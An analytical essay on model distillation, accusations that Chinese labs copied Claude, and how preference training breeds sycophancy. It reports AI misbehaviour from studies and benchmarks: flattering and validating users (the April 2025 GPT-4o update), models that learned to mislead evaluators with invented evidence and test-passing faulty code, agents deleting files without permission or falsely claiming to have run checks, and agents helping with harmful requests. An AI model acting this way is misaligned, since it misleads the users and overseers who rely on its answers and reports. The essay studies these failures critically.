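Training a model on another model's output is called distillation, or imitation. In the original technique, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Someone who uses a closed model through its API normally gets only the tokens it picked. If the teacher gives "However" a probability of 70% and "But" 20%, the user sees one word and no percentages. Lambert therefore explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that people now use "distillation" to mean training on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote.

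Synthetic data still pulls the student towards the same target. Let T(y|x) be the probability that the teacher gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and S(y|x) the student's probability for that answer. Training lowers −log S(y|x) for the saved answers. Averaged over the teacher's answers, this quantity is

E[−log S(y|x)] = H(T) + KL(T‖S).

H(T) measures how much the teacher's answers vary, which the student can't change. KL(T‖S) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two are identical. A student with enough capacity and enough examples would therefore answer like the teacher.

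The teacher's probabilities already include the effect of its preference training. Under the reinforcement learning objective given earlier, the best possible assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

so answers that the reward model scores highly become common. A student that reproduces these probabilities acts as if it had trained on the same reward, although its developer never saw any of the human judgements behind it.

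In practice, copying takes several steps, which Lambert sets out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*:

1. Collect prompts, typically about a million. This is often the hardest part.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if there is a way to extract it.
3. Filter out the bad answers.
4. Train the student on the rest, as example answers.
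5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student has to make its own attempts.

The last step limits what copying can do, because another model's attempts can't replace the student's own. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Teams that publish their training data have struggled to update their recipes to use the newest teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better.

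A developer can also copy a closed model's judgements instead of its answers. The developer has the closed model compare pairs of answers and uses the results for preference training, as AI2 did for part of Olmo 3's data. This directly transfers the closed model's preferences, including any that people don't share.

### The imitators of 2023

An early experiment suggested that training on a closed model's output transfers the qualities people notice in answers much more readily than it transfers knowledge. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of imitation-model answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

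On tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, however, the imitators improved little or not at all on their base models, and some did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. Training on a narrow set of factual questions improved scores on similar questions, so imitation could transfer a specific skill if the developer targeted it. The imitators also learned to avoid toxic language, as ChatGPT does. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and raters who didn't check the facts could easily miss the difference.

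A small gap in votes can therefore hide a large gap in capability. Newer models show a milder version of this. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, the same share expected for Gemini 4 Carbon against Kimi K3. Yet OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and GPT-5 mini scores more than four points lower on Epoch's capability index.

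The 2023 result doesn't mean that distillation transfers only style. DeepSeek later trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on output from its own DeepSeek-R1, including the reasoning. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests and a science test:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
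| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

These students learned real skills. They started from stronger base models than the imitation models of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that this kind of distillation takes around 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. But the measured gap between student and teacher still depends on the test. The 7B student is within 5 percentage points of its teacher on MATH but 24 points behind on the harder AIME. Everyday chat prompts may also show only a small gap, since most good models can handle them.

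If today's open-weight models were like the imitators of 2023, they would do better in votes than on capability tests. The earlier comparisons of chat results with capability do not show this pattern, but that is reassuring only if the benchmarks are sound. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but that their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks, which developers can target in training. Public tests and chat votes could therefore both understate the gap between open and closed models.

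### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. By September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it was accusing seven Chinese companies and reporting higher counts.

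| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company. All these figures are allegations by a competitor that also campaigns for export controls on chips. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an American report that is otherwise sympathetic to the accusations, notes that nobody has independently verified the earlier counts. The rows also cover different periods, so they don't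 show which company copied fastest. An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted for Zhipu over ten days in June served to clean up data Zhipu had already collected.

According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, coding and agent skills, but some of the alleged uses concern preferences directly. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Zhipu allegedly used Claude to judge its models' outputs and score training data, and Xiaomi to judge the quality of certain answers.

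Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in ten days. If Moonshot had done this with prompts from Arena, voters would have been judging Claude under Kimi's name. There is no evidence that it did, and Arena could check by comparing answers from Moonshot's service with answers from the downloaded weights.

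In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further than Anthropic and called distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. They say DeepSeek copied question answering, assistant skills and creative writing, among other things, and they list customer service dialogue for Alibaba. These are closer than coding to what chat voters see.

Some details in the agencies' account are doubtful. They say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and the original R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied, though OpenAI releases that model's weights for free.

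The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A month earlier, Lambert had judged that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because their release dates were too close. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and Kimi K3 was available by mid-July. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's copying is mostly about its Opus models, and the only attempt to copy Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Lambert's view seems more likely given the public evidence, though the agencies may have evidence they haven't published.

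Chinese replies mostly dispute the motive behind the accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Chen and Zhang of the state-run Global Times quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a standard industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Alibaba didn't answer the newspaper's request for comment. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

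Copying also happens openly in the other direction. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began its post-training with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal because Moonshot publishes that model's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' answers.

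### How much copying narrows the gap

The volume of data Anthropic reports would be enough to affect a model's training. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the example answers for Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion. At the same rate, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But the length of an exchange is a guess, and more data from a strong teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse.

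The closest thing to an estimate of distillation's effect comes from Epoch AI, and its author calls it a weak guess. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap "several times", leaving perhaps a two- or threefold disadvantage. The evidence is thin, and part of it is that Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of its training methods. The estimate is also about computing power, and there is no good way to convert it into votes.

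Others think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's output is a very efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but argues that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without it. Lambert also doubts that distillation is crucial, and thinks its share of the final result is shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning. Lambert builds open models that use synthetic data, so both sides of this argument have a stake in it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider it plausible that distillation has a significant influence, and single it out because it would be relatively easy to stop.

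The effect of copying is hard to measure directly. A copied model sometimes claims to be Claude, and Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, use a model's statements about its own identity as one sign of copying. But a model could also learn to call itself Claude from transcripts on the web, and these statements don't show how much capability it gained by copying. SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks can't separate those gains from the results of a developer's own work.

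Tighter restrictions could provide a better test. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic has made it harder to trick the model into revealing the rest. If copying is as important as the US agencies believe, Chinese models should fall further behind. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. But export controls and problems with Chinese chips could cause the same delay, so a longer lag alone would not show that copying was the cause.

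### Inherited preferences

At least some of the preference alignment in open-weight models comes from closed ones, whether or not the disputed allegations are true. AI2 openly used GPT-4o's answers to train Tülu 3 and GPT-4.1's judgements to train Olmo 3, and OpenAI had trained both GPT models on human preferences. The influence can also pass through several models. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o. If that is true, Thinking Machines' Inkling may have picked up some of OpenAI's preference training through Kimi K2.

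The share is unknown, and for Kimi K3 it could be small. Moonshot has its own users and does its own reinforcement learning, and most of what Anthropic says Moonshot copied was agent work and coding. Still, the 39-point gap in chat isn't a comparison of two independent efforts to learn what people like. A developer can come close to the leaders in votes without equally good feedback data, so the small gap is poor evidence that open-weight developers have caught up in collecting it.

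Better feedback data doesn't guarantee closed developers a lasting lead either. They can keep their strongest models private, but then those models get no votes. They can hide a model's reasoning, which makes its capabilities harder to copy, but they can't hide the length, layout and tone of its answers from customers. The qualities voters like in a closed model may therefore be easier to copy than its capabilities.

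## When higher approval does not mean a better model

Some qualities that win votes make a model worse. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a developer who trains on their approval may teach a model to agree whether or not the user is right. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy or users' interests to tell them what they want to hear.

### How approval turns into flattery

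A reward model learns from which answers raters chose, not from why they chose them. In an invented example, a user believes something false. Raters give an answer 2 points if it looks correct to them and another half point if it agrees with the user. A polite correction earns 2 points. An answer that endorses the mistake earns 2.5 points if the rater misses the error, but only half a point if the rater notices it. If raters notice with probability *p*, the wrong answer earns on average

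2(1 − p) + 0.5,

which is more than 2 whenever *p* is below 25%.

If raters catch one such error in five, the wrong answer averages 2.1 points, a lead of 0.1. Under the reward model's formula, it then wins only 52.5% of comparisons. But under the formula given earlier for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.1/β), or about 7.4 when β is 0.05. A model that endorsed the user's mistake 10% of the time before this training would endorse it 45% of the time afterwards.

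Flattery is also easier to learn than correctness. A model needs the relevant knowledge to give better medical answers, but almost any model can learn to agree and to sound sure. A model that does this gains more approval when raters overlook confident errors, as they did in the experiments described earlier.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. When they optimised an assistant against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A developer who watches only the small model's score therefore can't see when the assistant stops improving.

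Replacing human raters with models doesn't remove the problem. Arena reported in September 2026 that judge models pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick those answers, so training on their judgments may reward different irrelevant qualities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

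OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

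Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but neither their checks nor the tests required for release covered sycophancy. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

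The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

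This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain. The failure of the user test is easier to explain, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, which training had already rewarded. A flaw that makes answers more likeable will pass such a test, however many people take part. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

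The case also complicates the idea that private feedback gives closed developers an advantage. OpenAI had more of this feedback than almost anyone, and using more of it apparently made the model worse here.

### Advice that people like too much

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. They ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described in writing and read an AI model's response. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some participants got a sycophantic model and the rest got one more willing to challenge them.

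| Effect of the sycophantic model | Written conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. These percentages compare the average ratings of the two groups.

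The experiments measured people's intentions straight after reading or chatting, not whether they later apologised. In a real quarrel, the participant may also have been right, so being less willing to give way isn't necessarily a harm. Even so, the study shows why approval is a poor guide to this kind of advice, since the person rating it has described only one side of the conflict and the other person doesn't get to rate it.

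### Errors that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for a similar effect on factual tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classical method of preference training. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem.

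After preference training, the models convinced more people but didn't solve more tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on the programming tasks. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests a hurried evaluator would try.

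The result is less secure than its frequent citation suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in 2025 and concluded that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The original study is therefore better evidence of what can happen when the reward barely tracks correctness than of what ordinary preference training does. Its models were also small and are now long out of date.

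### Is either side more sycophantic?

In comparisons of sycophancy, neither closed nor open-weight models do consistently better. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from both groups. On some 3,000 requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 86% of the time, compared with 39% for people. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Google's closed Gemini did so least often, at 18%, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen most often, at 79%.

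The models ranked differently on the third set, which contained more than 6,000 descriptions of harmful or dishonest actions. Qwen endorsed the fewest, 20%, and the open-weight DeepSeek model endorsed the most, about 70%. A model's willingness to side with someone in a quarrel is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will approve of plain wrongdoing.

Mathematics showed a clearer gap between two models. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 accepted the false statement 29% of the time, compared with 70% for the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1. Telling DeepSeek to check the statement first lowered its rate to 36%, which means much of the gap came from default behaviour that a user could change with one instruction.

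An undated forum analysis, *What is LMArena actually measuring*, suggests that sycophancy may have raised some Arena ratings. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,418, which is 43 points above what its release date would predict, and did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test of whether models reinforce users' delusions. However, the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded its prediction by 71 points. The analysis acknowledges that its sample is small and that changes in Arena's method could explain the pattern. Release date is also a crude predictor of ratings, since some models are better than others from the same month.

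Newer tests use longer and more realistic situations. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, put models through 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who increase the pressure over several turns. Sycophancy is tested under honesty, one of six categories. A judge model assigns the scores, and Prolific, Petrova's employer, reports that they correlate at 0.84 with human scores. But the judge was much less reliable at identifying specific failures, scoring only 0.33 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged failures that are real with the share of real failures that it flags. Such a benchmark can separate good models from bad ones overall, but a small difference in sycophancy between an open-weight and a closed model would mean little.

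A developer's choice of training data probably matters more than whether it publishes the weights. For example, the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3 made it give in to users. Copying another model's answers or judgements can pass on its sycophancy along with the qualities the developer wanted.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Users can't penalise a failure they don't notice. If an agent falsely reports that it has run all the tests, the user may well thank it. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, is meant to count such false claims in agent sessions, along with unauthorised actions and false attribution.

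The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena named the closed models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers, and found that newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Arena launched the index as it announced a $200 million funding round, so it had a commercial reason to present the index as important, though that is no evidence against the results.

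The fact that three closed models rank near the top doesn't show how far behind the open-weight models are. The first edition didn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on several other measures, because Arena only added it to its agent rankings on 24 October.

The index doesn't seem to follow the chat ranking closely. In mid-November, Google and Meta each had a model above the open-weight Kimi K3 in the chat ranking, but neither has one among the three that Arena singled out for alignment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, each have a model among those three, though neither had one above Kimi K3 in the chat ranking. This is only a rough check, because it compares companies rather than identical models and the dates are more than a month apart.

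The match with coding is also loose. On 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second on Arena's Coding Index, but GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th and no version of Grok was in the top fifteen. A false report of success could even raise the praise score that counts towards the Coding Index, and only the Alignment Index is designed to count such a report as a failure.

The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. That is enough to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 3%, but not 0.2% from 0.3%. The ranking will therefore be least certain for the rarest failures, which may be the most harmful. The index may also partly measure capability, since a model that can finish a job has fewer opportunities to falsely report success.

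### Dangerous requests

Arena also tests what agents do when users themselves ask for something harmful. Its first agent safety ranking, published on 3 December 2026, covers 15 open-weight models and no closed ones. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, Arena selected 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each model every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether it had helped.

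The models complied with requests for dangerous work in about 15% of runs on average, but the rate varied widely. Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the second safest of the group and also the best open-weight model in web development, so a model can be popular with users and still refuse most dangerous work.

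Over five attempts, the average share of requests that a model helped with at least once rose to 28.8%. If every request had the same 15% chance of success on each attempt, the figure would be about 56%. The models must therefore refuse most requests consistently and comply repeatedly with certain others. Requests for help with fraud succeeded more often than requests for help with hacking (18.9% against 11.6%).

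When a model's first step was to use a tool, it went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking some action. One possible reason is that refusal training consists largely of written replies and carries over poorly to actions. But models may also be more likely to start work at once on requests that look innocent, and the ranking doesn't separate the two explanations.

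Arena plans to test closed models in the same way. Until it does, the 15% figure can't show whether open-weight models are less safe than closed ones. The most compliant open-weight model helped about twelve times as often as the least compliant, so "open-weight" is too broad a category for judging safety.

### Preferences as a measure of usefulness

The simplest argument for training on preferences is that users know what they need better than a developer does. A developer cannot write rules that predict how much detail a nurse wants at the end of a shift, or which of two jokes suits a wedding speech. Users can easily show such preferences by choosing between two answers, without having to explain them.

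The users who tried the April update of GPT-4o also liked it, which looks like a strong counterexample. A defender can reply that OpenAI asked them too soon, because people judged each answer within seconds and might have judged it differently after following its advice for a month. On this view, the remedy is better preference data, collected later or from people who know how the advice turned out.

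Later feedback is scarce, though, and hard to trace to a single answer. It also would not always reveal the harm. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so a company that measured success by returning users would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

For some tasks, a developer can check the result instead of asking for approval. In November 2026, Arena described agents that test an application by using it. Reinforcement learning with a reward based only on these interactions raised a model's Arena score by 50 points. People evidently like applications that work, so training a model to build working applications can win votes even when votes are not the target. This method is not available for tasks that have no such test, such as giving advice about a marriage.

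### Preference training as a foundation for safety

Others value preference training mainly as a step towards safer models. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that researchers needed a basic working method before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising models whose work people can't evaluate. He was responding to critics who thought the method had mostly made AI more commercially valuable and so accelerated its development.

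The evidence supports a modest version of this argument. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, and a model can learn to refuse from comparisons if raters prefer refusals. But AI2's Tülu 3 70B and Olmo 3.1 32B became slightly less safe during the preference stage. Preference training moves a model towards what the judges prefer, so it improves safety only if they look for safety and can recognise it.

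### The case against preference as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that better feedback would not be enough, because preferences are the wrong thing to align a model with. They first object that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. One voter may choose a reassuring medical answer because it is accurate and another because it is comforting, but the reward model receives the same data from both.

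They also doubt that a single score can represent what people value. Suppose a patient can't choose between a blunt diagnosis and a gentler, vaguer one. If the two were equally good, correcting a small spelling mistake in the blunt version should make it the better one. Many patients would still be unable to choose. In symbols, a scoring function *s* with

s(blunt) = s(gentle) and s(corrected blunt) > s(blunt)

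must also have s(corrected blunt) > s(gentle), which is a preference the patient doesn't have. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. A reward model has to rank the answers anyway, because it gives each of them one number.

Their third objection is that preferences can be consistent and still not deserve to be satisfied. Someone may always prefer to hear that the other person in a quarrel is entirely to blame. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't rule out this preference, as long as the person's choices don't contradict one another.

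"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social role instead of with preferences. An accountant, for example, has duties to the client, the tax authority and the public, so client satisfaction alone does not make an accountant good. An AI assistant would have comparable duties, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

The argument from incommensurable values is probably the least damaging in practice. Reward models predict probabilities, so they can represent the spelling correction as moving a choice from 50% to 50.1%, and an error that small matters little. The objection about which preferences deserve weight is much stronger, because it can't be resolved with more data or a better statistical model.

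The proposal raises the problem of who gets to set the standards. A company's rules may have less legitimacy than millions of votes, and people who negotiate over standards will disagree partly because they want different things. Preferences would still influence the negotiation, but they would no longer be the direct target of training.

Once the standards exist, developers also need a way to teach them to a model. They can still use preference training, but ask raters which of two answers better follows a rule instead of which one they like more. OpenAI already uses both kinds of reward signal, and the GPT-4o update shows how much their relative weight matters.

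Arena faces the same choice in its factuality ranking, launched in July 2026. It labelled more than 2 million factual claims in answers from about 130,000 chat comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. It then fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the votes and the factuality results, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. A model can hardly reach the top if it often gets facts wrong, or if it makes no errors but is unhelpful.

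If the score is a simple weighted average of wins in the votes and in the factuality comparisons, a rival that won two thirds of the factuality comparisons would overtake a model with a 39-point lead in votes. If factuality had a weight of 10%, the rival could not catch up even by winning 90% of those comparisons. The votes can't determine the right weight, so Arena had to decide how much accuracy should count against popularity.
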